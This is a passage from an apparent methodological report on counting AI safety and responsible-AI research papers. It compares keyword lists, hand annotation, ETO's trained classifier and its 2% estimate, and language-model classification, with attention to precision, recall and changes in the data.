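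Five years earlier, Juric and colleagues had searched much more widely. Only one of their 13 searches used the same two phrases, and the others covered topics such as adversarial examples, reward hacking and value alignment. They adjusted the searches on Scopus until about 90% of a sample of results was relevant, then ran them on Web of Science and Google Scholar. The papers they studied dated from 1985 to 2019. They found that safety research had grown strongly since 2015, mainly because of work on interpretability, and that there was very little on AI policy before 2018.

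The 90% figure measures precision, and recall is unknown. Juric and colleagues left out some topics, including verifiability, because they could not find a search that gave clean results. Their broader searches could let in irrelevant papers. The one for interpretability accepted any record, in any field, that contained "artificial intelligence" and either "interpretable" or "interpretability". This may be why the most common source of technical safety papers was the journal *Expert Systems with Applications*, and why "fuzzy systems" was a keyword on 929 papers. A fuzzy system reasons with rules such as "if demand is high, order more stock", and its designers may well call it interpretable without any interest in AI safety.

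### A checklist for the corpus and the total

- Choose the corpus to suit the question. Proceedings are best for finding out what leading machine learning researchers work on, while a question about worldwide research needs a large database.
- Before counting, look up 20 or 30 papers that clearly belong to the field, including some preprints and workshop papers. If many are missing, the corpus is unsuitable.
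- Report the database, the date of the download, and the years, languages and types of document covered.
- Take the safety papers and the total from the same corpus, and apply the same filters to both. If the sorting method needs an abstract, remove papers without abstracts from the total as well.
- Explain how AI papers were separated from the rest, and publish the total as well as the share, so that readers can try a different one.
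- Don't treat a blank label as a "no". ETO publishes its AI and AI safety labels for papers in OpenAlex, and its AI label is blank when a paper has no English title or abstract for the models to read.
- Merge duplicates, and say whether each paper's date is that of the preprint or the final version.
- Mark the latest two years as provisional if the data come from a large database.
- For country figures, give the percentage of papers with no known country and say whether the counting is whole or fractional.
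- Recalculate the share with at least one other reasonable total, and publish both results if they differ much.

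## Counting with keyword lists: trends at NeurIPS, FAccT and other conferences

The quickest way to sort a corpus is to search it for keywords. A researcher lists terms that papers on the subject tend to use, and a program flags every paper that contains at least one of them. People or a language model may then check the matches. Anyone with the same list and the same papers can repeat the count. But the method sorts papers by their wording, so it can miss a relevant paper that uses none of the listed terms and flag an unrelated paper that happens to contain one.

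A keyword count can change depending on whether the program searches for whole words or strings of letters. ACM FAccT's *List of accepted papers* includes *Emotion AI in Job Interviews: Injustice, Emotional Labor, Identity, and Privacy*, which plainly concerns ethics. Stanford HAI's keywords include "justice" and "data privacy", but not "injustice" or "privacy" alone. A search for whole words would therefore miss this title, while a search for strings would find "justice" inside "injustice". But a string search would also find the keyword "audit" in "auditory", and so match a paper on how the ear processes speech.

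The researcher also has to decide which part of each paper to search. Titles are short and often uninformative, but full texts contain too much. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) notes that NeurIPS first asked authors for a statement of their work's broader impacts in 2020. A search of full texts would probably show a burst of interest in ethics that year, even if the research had not changed. Searching titles and abstracts is a reasonable compromise.

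### The AI Index list and its results

To sort papers from its six conferences, Stanford HAI uses a list of 62 terms in four groups.

| Subtopic | Keywords |
|---|---|
| Fairness and bias | Algorithmic, group, individual or representational fairness; fairness and bias; fair ML; fair data practices; unfair; unfairness; bias detection; bias mitigation; discrimination; nondiscrimination; justice; equity in AI; ethical algorithm design |
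| Privacy and data governance | Differential privacy; data privacy; inference privacy; privacy by design; privacy-preserving; machine unlearning; anonymity; confidentiality; data breach, ethics, governance, integrity, protection or transparency; secure data storage; trustworthy data curation |
| Security and safety | Safety; security; security ethics; cybersecurity; attacks; adversarial attack; adversarial learning; red teaming; ethical hacking; threat detection; fraud detection; vulnerability assessment; forensic analysis; audits; AI incident |
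| Transparency and explainability | Transparency; algorithmic transparency; interpretability; interpretable models; explainability; model explainability; explainable AI; explainable models; xAI; outcome explanation; human-understandable decisions; causality; causal reasoning; audit; auditing |

Some of these terms affect the count far more than others. Few abstracts would contain "trustworthy data curation", while "safety" and "attacks" can turn up in papers about traffic or heart disease. "Causality" is listed under transparency, but a paper on causality could equally be about whether a drug works. The list puts "audits" under security but "audit" and "auditing" under transparency, so a paper's subtopic can depend on whether it uses the singular or the plural.

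The printed list may also be incomplete. Stanford HAI gives "bias" as an example of its most ambiguous keywords, but the list includes it only in longer phrases. "Fairness" doesn't appear on its own either. If the search used both words on their own, anyone who reran the count from the appendix would get a lower total.

The list is essentially the same in the 2024 and 2026 editions, but Stanford HAI changed how it checks the matches. In 2024, people verified the category of the flagged papers. By 2026, people checked only the matches for the most ambiguous keywords, and a language model judged the others from their titles and abstracts. Both kinds of check can remove papers that don't belong, but they can't recover papers that the keywords missed because they cover only the matches.

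The table below gives the number of accepted papers that Stanford HAI counted. The subtopics overlap.

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All responsible AI papers | 329 | 489 | 644 | 696 | 992 | 1,278 | 1,521 |
| Security and safety | 162 | 168 | 215 | 285 | 276 | 521 | 641 |
| Fairness and bias | 57 | 98 | 150 | 169 | 212 | 408 | 462 |
| Transparency and explainability | 89 | 134 | 189 | 231 | 393 | 355 | 405 |
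| Privacy and data governance | 39 | 124 | 150 | 92 | 213 | 186 | 248 |

The total rose 4.6-fold in six years, but the conferences also grew, so Stanford HAI describes the share at the general conferences, about 8%, as flat since 2019.

Security and safety, which Stanford HAI calls the largest and fastest-growing subtopic, added the most papers in 2025, but privacy grew faster in percentage terms, by 33% compared with 23%. Over the whole period, fairness grew eightfold, while security and safety grew about fourfold, more slowly than any other subtopic. Its share of responsible AI papers fell from 49% in 2019 to 42% in 2025. This fall is odd, because chatbots came into wide use during those years and concern about their safety grew. The age of the keywords may be one reason for it.

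### Testing recall at FAccT and AIES

Almost every paper at FAccT and AIES should concern the ethics of AI or its effects on society, so a method that caught every relevant paper should flag nearly all of them. In 2025, Stanford HAI's method flagged only 67% of papers at FAccT and 55% at AIES.

AIES's *Poster Sessions* (2025), for example, lists a paper by Luca Nannini on how the EU AI Act's high-risk category applies to recommender systems that profile their users. The paper is clearly within the conference's subject, but its title contains none of the 62 keywords, so it would be counted only if its abstract included one.

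Low recall is only one possible explanation. ACM FAccT invites work on policy and on the "material, environmental, and economic effects of computational systems". A study of how much water data centres use could suit FAccT but fall outside all four subtopics, and it would then be correct to exclude it. The language model that checks the matches may also reject some papers that belong. Stanford HAI collects papers from conference websites, so the program would have little text to search if a page gave only authors and titles.

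If one in ten FAccT papers falls outside the four subtopics and every flagged paper belongs to one of them, recall is 67 out of 90, or 74%. If one in five papers falls outside, recall rises to 84%. The same assumptions give 61% and 69% for AIES. A reasonable guess is that the method finds about three-quarters of the relevant papers at FAccT and somewhat fewer at AIES.

Recall could be quite different at the general conferences. FAccT attracts lawyers and social scientists, who may write about surveillance or working conditions without using any of the listed terms. An engineer submitting a new privacy method to NeurIPS, however, will almost certainly call it "privacy-preserving" or mention "differential privacy". Recall for established technical subjects is therefore probably higher at NeurIPS than at FAccT. It may be much lower for newer subjects such as reward hacking, but the ethics conferences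 are a poor place to test this because they publish less such work.

FAccT and AIES are also useful for spotting changes in the method. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gave shares for 2024 of 69% at FAccT and 63% at AIES. In 2025, the share barely moved at FAccT but fell by almost nine percentage points at AIES. AIES is still a conference about AI, ethics and society, so its authors probably did not lose interest in the subject. They may have used different words or chosen topics outside the four categories, or the checking may have become stricter.

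### Separating changes in research from changes in method

Several figures in the series jump by far more than chance would explain. A count of about 200 papers might vary randomly by 15 or so from year to year, but the number of fairness papers rose by 196 in 2024.

| What changed | Before | After | More likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security and safety papers, 2023 to 2024 | 276 | 521 | Research, at least in part |
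| Fairness papers, 2023 to 2024 | 212 | 408 | Unclear, perhaps both |
| Share at NeurIPS, 2023 to 2024 | 13.8% | 9.0% | Data or method |
| Share at ICML, 2023 to 2024 | 3.4% | 8.2% | Data or method |
| Share at AAAI, 2024 to 2025 | 13.4% | 8.0% | Data or method |
| Papers from the United States, 2024 to 2025 | 788 | 394 | Mostly data or method |
| Papers from China, 2024 to 2025 | 322 | 812 | Both |

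The 2024 edition covered 2019 to 2023, and each later edition added one year. The yearly totals up to 2024 are identical in the 2025 and 2026 editions, which suggests that Stanford HAI did not sort the older papers again when it added new ones. All seven changes in the table compare one edition's data with data added in the next, so any difference in how the papers were collected or checked would affect them.

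The rise in security and safety papers is the easiest to believe. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so researchers writing for the 2024 conferences had a new kind of system to attack and defend. The rise in fairness papers is harder to explain. Researchers did start testing chatbots for bias, but fairness was already a well-established subject, and it's not obvious why interest in it would double in one year while transparency papers fell by 10% and privacy papers by 13%. The 2025 edition gives the fall in privacy papers as 14.5%, apparently because it divided by the 2024 count instead of the 2023 one.

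NeurIPS and ICML attract many of the same researchers, but the share at NeurIPS was four times the share at ICML in 2023 and within a percentage point of it in 2024. Stanford HAI's figures by conference suggest that the 2023 gap comes from a problem with the NeurIPS data for that year. Privacy papers at NeurIPS went from 48 in 2022 to 160 in 2023 and 71 in 2024, and transparency papers went from 89 to 183 to 83. Researchers don't take up and drop a subject that quickly. These swings also mean that "flat since 2019" overstates how steady the shares were. All four general conferences ended up near 8%, but the share changed erratically in at least three of them.

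Growth in the number of papers AAAI accepted could have lowered the share on responsible AI, but it would explain the whole drop only if AAAI had accepted 67% more papers than the year before and no additional ones on responsible AI. Stricter checking seems more likely to explain much of the drop. AAAI includes research that uses "security" in other senses, such as work on scheduling guards' patrols, so careful checking would probably remove more matches there than at ICML.

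The country figures are the least reliable. The number of responsible AI papers from the United States fell by exactly half in a year when the total rose by 19%, so the US share dropped from 62% to 26%. American universities and companies can't have abandoned this research so suddenly, and an exact halving is odd enough that it's worth checking whether papers were counted twice in one of the two years.

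The country data changed too. The 2025 edition credited the United States with 669 papers in 2024 and China with 268. A year later, Stanford HAI raised these figures to 788 and 322 without changing the total of 1,278 papers, so it must have assigned countries differently or obtained more complete records.

China's rise is easier to accept, because Stanford HAI also finds that China leads in AI publications overall. Papers from Singapore also increased from 39 to 112, and those from Hong Kong from 46 to 98, but a change in how the program reads authors' addresses could have affected the counts for all three places. China probably did overtake the United States, or come close, but the two-to-one ratio needs to be checked against the underlying papers before anyone quotes it.

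### Earlier counts in the AI Index

The series that begins in 2019 replaced several older counts. For its 2021 edition, Stanford HAI used a count by Marcelo Prates, Pedro Avelar and Luis Lamb of the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul in Brazil. They searched paper titles from 2000 to 2019 at six conferences on AI, machine learning and robotics, and found ethics keywords in 70 titles from 2019. The number had grown since 2015, but these titles were still a tiny share of the papers the conferences published.

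Their 28 keywords included "sentience", "unemployment", "fooling" and "law", but not "fairness", "transparency", "interpretability" or "safety". "Fooling" would match papers on tricking image classifiers, because such attacks were often described that way at the time. "Law" would match legal scholarship, but also any robotics paper whose title included "control law", the rule a machine uses to adjust its movements. A fairness paper would count only if its title also contained a keyword such as "ethical" or "machine bias". The low total therefore reflects the choice of keywords as much as the amount of research.

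The next two editions looked more closely at NeurIPS. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022) counted main-conference papers with a relevant word in the title, plus all papers at workshops on the same theme. Workshops are smaller meetings attached to the conference, and organisers propose new ones each year. By this measure, NeurIPS had two papers on fairness and bias in 2015, 34 in 2017 and 168 in 2021. The 2023 edition reported 381 for 2022.

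Workshops account for most of that last jump. They contributed 118 fairness papers in 2021 and 310 in 2022, while the main conference went from 50 to 71. The total for interpretability fell from 41 to 24 in 2022 because workshops, which had contributed 23 papers the year before, contributed none. The number of interpretability papers at the main conference rose by one-third. Stanford HAI suggested that the workshops' themes had changed. Because such changes can distort the totals, the main-conference figures are a better guide to the trend, even though a search of titles misses many papers.

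The AI Index also tracked the size of FAccT, but its figures are easy to misread. A chart that groups accepted papers by authors' type of employer shows 71 in 2018, 166 in 2019, 244 in 2020, 302 in 2021 and 772 in 2022. Stanford HAI concluded that accepted submissions had grown tenfold in four years. But the figures for 2018 to 2021 add up to 783, and when Benjamin Laufer and his colleagues downloaded the complete proceedings for those years, they found only 224 papers.

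The chart appears to count authors' affiliations. The 2022 edition refers to 53 authors from industry where the chart shows 53 papers, and the 2023 appendix explains how to count authors with more than one employer. On average, each paper accounts for about 3.5 of the chart's units. At that rate, the 2022 figure of 772 would mean roughly 220 papers, or fewer if teams had grown. That would still be about as many as in the previous four years combined.

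### What people found by reading the papers

Two groups read the ethics conferences' papers instead of searching them for words. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) covered the conference's 224 papers from 2018 to 2021, of which 186 were full-length articles and the rest extended abstracts. It recorded each paper's topic, application, dataset and research design, distinguishing eight kinds of qualitative design and six kinds of quantitative design.

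The researchers began with three topics from the conference's name: fairness, accountability and transparency. After trying the scheme on 20% of the papers, they added a fourth, long-term impact, because the first three did not cover what they were reading. A keyword search can't reveal a missing topic in this way, because it returns only papers that match topics someone has already thought of.

Laufer and colleagues found an outsized focus on machine learning and quantitative studies of fairness, which left less room for AI policy and governance. The AI Index's counts could not have shown this, because policy is not one of its four subtopics. Laufer and colleagues also sent a questionnaire to 918 people connected with FAccT. Some of the 60 who replied complained about weak peer review and close ties to industry, but with so few replies, the survey is much weaker evidence than their reading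 of the papers.

Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022), in *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, covered both FAccT and AIES. They annotated all 535 papers that the two conferences had published from 2018 to 2021 and analysed 526 of them. Two people annotated 91% of the papers independently. They asked three questions about each one:

- Does it deal with a concrete application or with people's actual experience?
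- How far does it address groups that AI harms or threatens?
- If it addresses such groups, does it name them?

They concluded that most of the papers had commendable goals but paid only shallow attention to the harm AI does to marginalised groups. Keywords are little help in judging how closely a paper examines such harm. A paper on "group fairness" may describe its groups only as A and B in an equation. Another may describe in detail how a welfare system wrongly cut off disabled claimants without using any term from the list.

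Keyword counts can also group together papers that use the same word in different senses. According to *A multidomain relational framework to guide institutional AI research and adoption* (2023), machine learning researchers understand "fairness" and "discrimination" differently from scholars of AI ethics. Machine learning researchers often treat fairness as a property that a program can calculate, such as equal error rates for men and women, while an ethicist may ask whether anyone should use the system at all.

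Reading the papers also has weaknesses, because the results depend partly on the readers' views. Calling a paper "shallow" is a judgement, and Birhane and colleagues argue openly for research that examines power and oppression, so readers with other priorities might have judged the same papers less harshly. Laufer and colleagues disclose that all five of them hold liberal or left-wing views and that three have long been involved in FAccT research. Having two annotators reduces careless mistakes but doesn't correct for an outlook they share.

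Reading also takes a lot of time. If two people each spend 10 minutes on every paper, 526 papers take about 175 hours of work in total, and the 55,794 papers in the LessWrong count would take about 18,600 hours.

The ethics conferences are becoming harder to read in full. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had 1,770 papers from FAccT and AIES for their 2026 study, so the two conferences must have published at least 1,200 more after the period Birhane and colleagues covered. That would be roughly 300 a year over four years, compared with about 130 a year from 2018 to 2021.

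The 224 papers that Laufer and colleagues coded by hand could still help improve the keyword counts. Running Stanford HAI's list on them would show which papers on fairness or transparency it misses. This would measure recall directly, without guessing how many FAccT papers fall outside the four subtopics.

### How changing vocabulary bends a trend

Researchers change their vocabulary, so a fixed keyword list that matched most of the relevant papers in one year may match far fewer a few years later. The measured trend can therefore be misleading even though the list treats every year's papers identically.

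Suppose a group of conferences published 5,000 papers in 2019, including 100 on AI safety, and 12,500 in 2025, including 400 on AI safety. In 2019, 80 of the 100 safety papers used a word on the keyword list. By 2025, many authors had switched to newer terms, and only 200 of the 400 safety papers used one on the list.

| | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 5,000 | 12,500 |
| Safety papers | 100 | 400 |
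| True share | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| Safety papers with a listed keyword | 80 | 200 |
| Flagged share | 1.6% | 1.6% |

The true share rises by 60%, but the keyword count shows no change at all.

The AI Index may have a similar problem. Its list lacks "alignment", "reward hacking", "guardrails" and "jailbreak", all of which have become common in research on language models. The word "safety" will still catch many papers that use these terms, because papers on guardrails, for example, often mention safety too. But the papers it misses may be one reason why Stanford HAI's share looks flat, while a language-model count of three of the same conferences found a steep rise in frontier safety research.

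Changes in vocabulary can also inflate a trend. If "safety" becomes fashionable, researchers may add the word to the abstract of an ordinary paper on making image classifiers more reliable. The keyword count then rises even though the research has not changed. Checking the matches helps only if the checker judges each paper by the research it describes, not by the wording of its abstract.

New terms can be hard to add to the list because older papers may use them in a different sense. "Alignment" is the obvious candidate, but in older machine learning papers it often means matching the words of a sentence to those of its translation. Researchers also use it for matching a picture to its caption. If Stanford HAI added the word for 2026 alone, that year's total would jump simply because the list had changed. If it also searched earlier years, it would have to remove many papers on translation.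 "Guardrails" is a safer addition because few older papers are likely to contain it.

A better approach is to test the list separately for each period. A researcher could read random samples of papers from 2019 and 2025, pick out the relevant ones, and calculate what fraction of them the keywords catch in each year. The missed papers also show which terms to add, and the researcher can then run the new list on every year.

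If the list still catches a different fraction of safety papers in each period, the researcher can correct for this by dividing each period's count by that fraction. In the example above, the keywords catch 80% of safety papers in 2019 and 50% in 2025. If the researcher has already removed the false matches, dividing 80 by 0.8 and 200 by 0.5 gives the true counts of 100 and 400.

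## Counting with a trained classifier: the Emerging Technology Observatory's 2% estimate

Testing and repairing a keyword list is practical for a few conferences whose authors share a vocabulary, but ETO had to sort well over a million AI articles from every kind of journal. ETO calls keyword searches "brittle" in *New features*, an announcement about its research tools. It therefore had people label a small set of articles and used those labels to train a classifier to sort the rest.

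### How ETO built the classifier

ETO's staff first gathered articles that might fit their definition of AI safety. Some were general AI articles from the merged corpus, and others were recent papers from safety-related conferences, workshops and online repositories. According to ETO's documentation, staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 of these articles and marked each one as relevant to AI safety or not. Other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of them and gave the same answer 75% of the time.

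ETO then added 15,000 unlabelled AI articles and labelled them using a technique called weak supervision, in which people write rough rules instead of reading every article. Each rule marks the articles it applies to as "safety" or "not safety", and software combines these marks into a provisional label. The labels are "weak" because many of them will be wrong, but they take very little work to produce.

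Suppose there are three rules:

- Rule A votes "safety" if the abstract contains "adversarial examples". It is right 90% of the time.
- Rule B votes "safety" if the abstract contains "fairness". It is right 75% of the time.
- Rule C votes "not safety" if the article appeared in a journal on wireless networks. It is right 90% of the time.

| Invented article | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C | Probability of "safety" |
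|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting face recognition from adversarial examples | Safety | Abstains | Abstains | 90% |
| Using adversarial examples to test the fairness of a hiring model | Safety | Safety | Abstains | 96% |
| Dividing bandwidth among phones with fairness | Abstains | Safety | Not safety | 25% |
| Compressing photographs faster | Abstains | Abstains | Abstains | No label |

The probabilities assume that each article starts with even odds and that the rules' errors are independent. Rule B's vote gives odds of three to one in favour of safety, and rule C's gives nine to one against. Multiplying these gives the bandwidth article odds of three to nine, or a 25% probability that it is about safety. In practice nobody knows each rule's accuracy beforehand, so the software usually estimates it from how often the rules agree.

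ETO used 83 rules, some of which its software had suggested. Of these, 69 looked for particular words, text patterns, publication venues or years. The other 14 checked which group an article belonged to after software had grouped articles by the wording of their titles and abstracts. ETO tested the rules on a development set, a 15% slice of its articles, and kept only those with a precision of at least 74%. In this set, 99% of the articles received a vote from at least one rule. The average article received 5.3 votes, and the rules contradicted each other on 10.5% of articles.

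In the last step, ETO trained a logistic regression on the weak labels. The model gives each feature of an article a positive or negative weight, adds up the weights and converts the sum into a probability that the article is safety research. It can use features that no rule mentions. For example, if articles on adversarial examples often contain the word "perturbation", the model can give that word a positive weight and then flag an article that never uses the phrase in rule A.

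ETO ran the finished classifier on all the English-language AI articles in its corpus. An article counts as AI safety only if ETO's separate AI models also flag it, so the total leaves out any safety paper that those models miss.

This method depends less on exact wording than a keyword list does, but most of its 83 rules still match words or patterns, so it probably shares some of the same weaknesses. The classifier also appears to date from May 2023, when ETO launched its Research Almanac, an online dashboard of research trends. ETO's log of major changes lists no updates to the classifier since then, while terms such as "jailbreak" have become much more common.

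### What the validation scores mean

ETO kept another 15% of the articles for testing. On this validation set, the classifier had a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8%. ETO also reports an F1 score of 76.3%, which combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

This kind of average, called the harmonic mean, is low if either of the two scores is low. A program that flagged every AI article would have a recall of 100% but a precision of only about 2%. The ordinary average of these is 51%, while the F1 score is 4%.

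ETO also gives an F1 score of 82.5% averaged over both classes, "safety" and "not safety". The score for "not safety" must therefore be about 88.7%. These figures are consistent only if about 31% of the labelled test articles were about safety, at least ten times the proportion in AI research as a whole. They also imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 13% of the test articles that were not about safety. That rate must be lower across the whole corpus, because the classifier flags only about 3% of all AI articles. The unrelated articles in the test were probably harder than usual to tell apart from safety research, since ETO had gathered articles that might be relevant. Precision across the whole corpus may therefore be quite different from the 73.1% measured on the test articles.

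The test was also fairly small. If ETO spread its labelled articles evenly across the three sets, the validation set had about 420, including about 130 on safety. With so few, chance alone could move the precision or recall by about seven percentage points in either direction.

Disagreement between the readers sets a more basic limit. They disagreed on about 64 of the 256 articles that two of them labelled, and a classifier can agree with only one reader on each of those. Even if it matched both readers on every other article, its average agreement with them could not exceed 87.5%. A clearer definition might raise this limit, but better software can't. ETO's scores imply that its classifier matched the human label on about 85% of the test articles, so it may already be near the limit.

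Raw agreement of 75% also overstates how consistent the readers were, because some agreement happens by chance. If each reader marked 31% of articles as safety, they would agree on 57% of articles even if they chose at random, and 75% is only about two-fifths of the way from 57% to perfect agreement. At the same 31% rate, the second reader would have confirmed only about 60% of the articles that the first marked as safety.

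The classifier, however, found 80% of the articles that ETO's staff had marked as safety, oddly doing better than a CSET researcher who used the same definition. The 256 articles may have been harder than the rest, or the classifier may have learned the habits of the people who supplied its labels and rules. If the second explanation is right, the scores measure how well the classifier imitates one group of readers, and another careful group could train a classifier on the same definition and get a noticeably different total.

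### Results in each edition

ETO reported its results in the article *The state of global AI safety research* in 2024 and in a second edition in 2025, and has since released newer data. The figures for 2019–2024 come from ETO's country tables.

| | First edition | Second edition | Newest data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 2017–2022 | 2018–2023 | 2019–2024 |
| Safety articles | About 30,000 | About 45,000 | About 56,000 (implied) |
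| Share of AI research | 2% | About 2% | About 3% (implied) |
| American share of safety articles | 40% | 30% | 21% |
| Chinese share of safety articles | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| American share of the most-cited safety articles | 58% | 44% | 30% |
| Safety articles with an American author | About 12,000 (implied) | About 13,500 (implied) | 11,829 |

When ETO announced the newest data in 2026, it did not give a new total or share for safety. The earlier estimate of 56,000 comes from the American figures, and the Chinese figures (6,772 articles and 12%) give almost the same total. Because ETO rounds its percentages, the total could be from about 55,000 to 58,000, and the share from 2.9% to 3.2%.

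The 2% estimate was rough from the start. ETO's *The state of global AI research*, a companion to the first edition, put the number of AI articles for 2017–2022 at about 1.2 million, which makes 30,000 safety articles 2.5% of the total. The second edition's figure is harder to reproduce. Its 45,000 safety articles round down to 2% only if there were more than 1.8 million AI articles in 2018–2023, at least 50% more than in the first edition, although the two periods share five of their six years. Either ETO had added many older AI articles to its corpus between editions, or the share was already closer to 3%.

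Both editions reported that safety research had roughly quadrupled over five years, growing by 315% from 2017 to 2022 and by 312% from 2018 to 2023. Its share of AI research grew less, because AI research as a whole also grew. From 2017 to 2022, total AI output grew by 121%, to 2.21 times its 2017 level, while safety output grew to 4.15 times its 2017 level. If safety had made up 1.5% of AI articles in 2017, it would have made up 2.8% in 2022 (1.5% × 4.15 ÷ 2.21).

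The yearly share therefore nearly doubled, but it started so low that the increase was only about one percentage point. ETO's headline figure doesn't show this increase because it combines six years into one share. The combined share also changes slowly between editions, since consecutive editions cover mostly the same years, and rounding to a whole percentage can hide the change.

Some of the measured growth may come from the classifier. ETO based some of its rules on publication year because it expected an article's date to help separate safety research from other work. If one of those rules labels older articles "not safety", the classifier will identify fewer of them as safety research, whatever their topic, and growth will look steeper than it was. ETO's documentation describes the rules only by type, so it's hard to say how large this effect might be.

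Safety articles also averaged more citations in the second edition, with 28 compared with 16 for AI articles as a whole. A few very highly cited papers can raise an average like this a lot.

America has the most safety articles in the newest data, followed by China, Germany, the United Kingdom and India. In AI research overall, China is well ahead of America. Among organisations, Carnegie Mellon University has the most safety articles (646), followed by Tsinghua University (588) and the Chinese Academy of Sciences (494). A comparison with ETO's tables for all AI research shows that safety makes up about 9% of IBM's published AI work, 7% of Microsoft's and 3% of Alibaba's.

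### Why the American share fell by half

The American share of safety articles fell from 40% to 30% to 21% in three overlapping periods. The counts show that a real decline in American safety research can't explain all of this drop.

The newest period drops 2018 and adds 2024. If the data for the years in between had stayed the same, the fall from about 13,500 articles to 11,829 would mean that American organisations published about 1,700 fewer safety articles in 2024 than in 2018. But in ETO's newest table, American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024. If that growth was steady, the 11,829 articles work out to about 1,500 in 2019 and 2,500 in 2024.

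The figure for 2018 would then have to be about 4,200, nearly three times the 2019 figure. It would probably also exceed the worldwide figure for 2018, which the second edition's total and growth rate imply was 3,000 to 4,000 safety articles. ETO must therefore have changed its data for the earlier years.

ETO's announcements confirm that it did. In 2025, ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* described a new system for identifying the organisations and countries an article's authors belong to. The system added more than 3.5 million country affiliations but also corrected earlier errors, which ETO warned had lowered some publication counts. ETO also removed the commercial database Web of Science and lost roughly 7% of its publications.

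The loss of Web of Science can explain only part of the fall in the number of articles. Removing 7% of 13,500 articles leaves about 12,600, and replacing 2018 with 2024 should have raised that number. The loss also shouldn't have affected the American share much, because ETO found that it was fairly even across regions and fields. The new affiliation system is a more likely cause of the American share's fall from 30% to 21%.

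The cause of the earlier fall from 40% to 30% is less clear. ETO logged no change to the corpus's affiliations between the first edition and October 2025, so unless the second edition already used the new system, something else must have changed. ETO's commentary doesn't explain the fall. In the second edition, ETO said that among the most-cited articles, American authors had dropped "a couple percentage points" relative to European authors, but its published figures show the American share of those articles falling by 14 points and the European share rising by two.

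Missing affiliations may explain part of the fall in America's share. ETO counts an article with no known country in the world total but not in any country's total, so a missing affiliation lowers one country's share without raising another's. This fits the figures well, since neither China nor Europe gained what America lost. China's share stayed at 12% throughout, and Europe's went from 19% to 18% between the first two editions. In the newest data, the shares of the ten leading countries add up to 57% for safety, compared with 69% for AI as a whole. Safety articles may be more likely to lack a known country, or they may come from a wider range of countries.

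One of ETO's sources, OpenAlex, may have made this worse. Jahn notes in *scholcomm analytics*, a blog about research data, that users reported a drop in affiliation coverage after OpenAlex released a new version in November 2025. ETO released its newest tables after that date but has not said whether the problem affected them.

Some of the decline is probably real. American safety research grew 66% from 2019 to 2024, the slowest growth of any country in the top ten. Research grew 109% in France, the next slowest, 365% in China and 1,481% in India. These growth rates all come from the same edition, so they are better evidence of a shift than the fall from 40% to 21%. Missing affiliations could distort them too, if more are missing in recent years.

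The share of each country's AI research that concerns safety is steadier. In America it was 5% in 2017–2021 and 4.5% in 2019–2024, and in China it rose from 1% to 1.5% between the same periods. Missing data distort this measure less, because an article with no recorded affiliation is left out of both the country's safety count and its AI count.

### How others repeated the 2%

The first edition's 2% soon spread beyond ETO, usually with fewer of its caveats.

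| Source | Figure | Explains the broad definition | Mentions the limit to English | Mentions uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semafor | 2% | Yes | No | Judgement calls in deciding what counts |
| DailyAI | 2%, and "less than 2%" | Lists topics only | No | No |
| Bengio and colleagues | 1–3% | No | No | "Estimated" |
| University of Oxford | 1–3% | No | No | "Estimated" |

The news site Semafor published the story first, and its account was the most careful of the four. It explained that ETO had chosen a definition wider than existential risk, and that companies don't publish all their safety research. It also reported that CSET had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, whose main backer, Dustin Moskovitz, is a prominent advocate of AI safety. ETO's broad definition makes the figure higher, though readers might suspect that such a funder would welcome a low one.

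Semafor left out some important limits. It reported that 5% of American AI papers were about safety, compared with 1% of Chinese papers, without saying that ETO had excluded articles published only in Chinese. It also didn't mention that the classifier makes mistakes. The first edition's summary didn't discuss these mistakes either, although it called its figures estimates. ETO added a note about false positives to the second edition.

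Two days after Semafor's story, DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) changed the figure to "less than 2%" in its opening summary, although the figure is slightly above 2% by ETO's totals. The article said the counted papers were about "AI safety, ethics, robustness, or governance". That makes the count sound broader than it was, because ETO leaves out theoretical work on ethics and most research on public policy.

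Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) then drew on the figure in a much more prominent paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which *Science* published in May 2024. They wrote that "only an estimated 1-3% of AI publications are on safety", citing ETO's Almanac and the earlier CSET study by Toner and Acharya, who had found that their three areas of safety research made up less than 1% of AI papers. Acharya also co-wrote the *Science* paper. A range is more honest than a single number here, but it partly reflects the two sources' different definitions of safety research.

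The paper is mainly about extreme risks, such as people losing control of autonomous AI systems, and probably only a small part of ETO's 2% concerns those risks. A narrower count would have given a lower figure, so the broad count doesn't weaken the argument that such research is scarce. It also fits some of Bengio and colleagues' recommendations. They ask companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, and their list of research needs includes robustness, interpretability and reducing bias, all of which ETO counts.

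The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), a press release about the paper, repeated the 1–3% figure as evidence that safety research was "seriously lacking". It did not define safety or give a source for the figure. Readers could easily have assumed the figure covered only work on preventing the catastrophes the release describes, but it also included research on biased credit scores and image recognition in fog.

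## Counting with a language model that reads abstracts

ETO built its classifier from hand-labelled articles and rough rules. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* describes the result as "a model that's emulating humans applying our definition". A language model can apply the definition directly. The researcher writes the definition into a prompt (the model's instructions), adds a paper's title and abstract, and asks which category the paper belongs to. A short program repeats this for every paper and saves the answers.

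CSET has used this method for other subjects. In 2024, Aiken and colleagues used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to find research on developing language models and on designing and making chips. They first prompted the model to summarise each paper in one sentence, then to classify the summary. They labelled a few papers by hand to develop the prompts and a larger random sample to test them, but far fewer in total than they would have needed to train a classifier.

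For papers on chips, the method had a precision of 86% and a recall of 73%, about as good as the classifier that CSET trained for cybersecurity. For papers on language models, its precision was 88% and its recall was 100%. The perfect recall was probably measured on only a few papers, because the subject is a tiny part of CSET's corpus.

### Gains and risks

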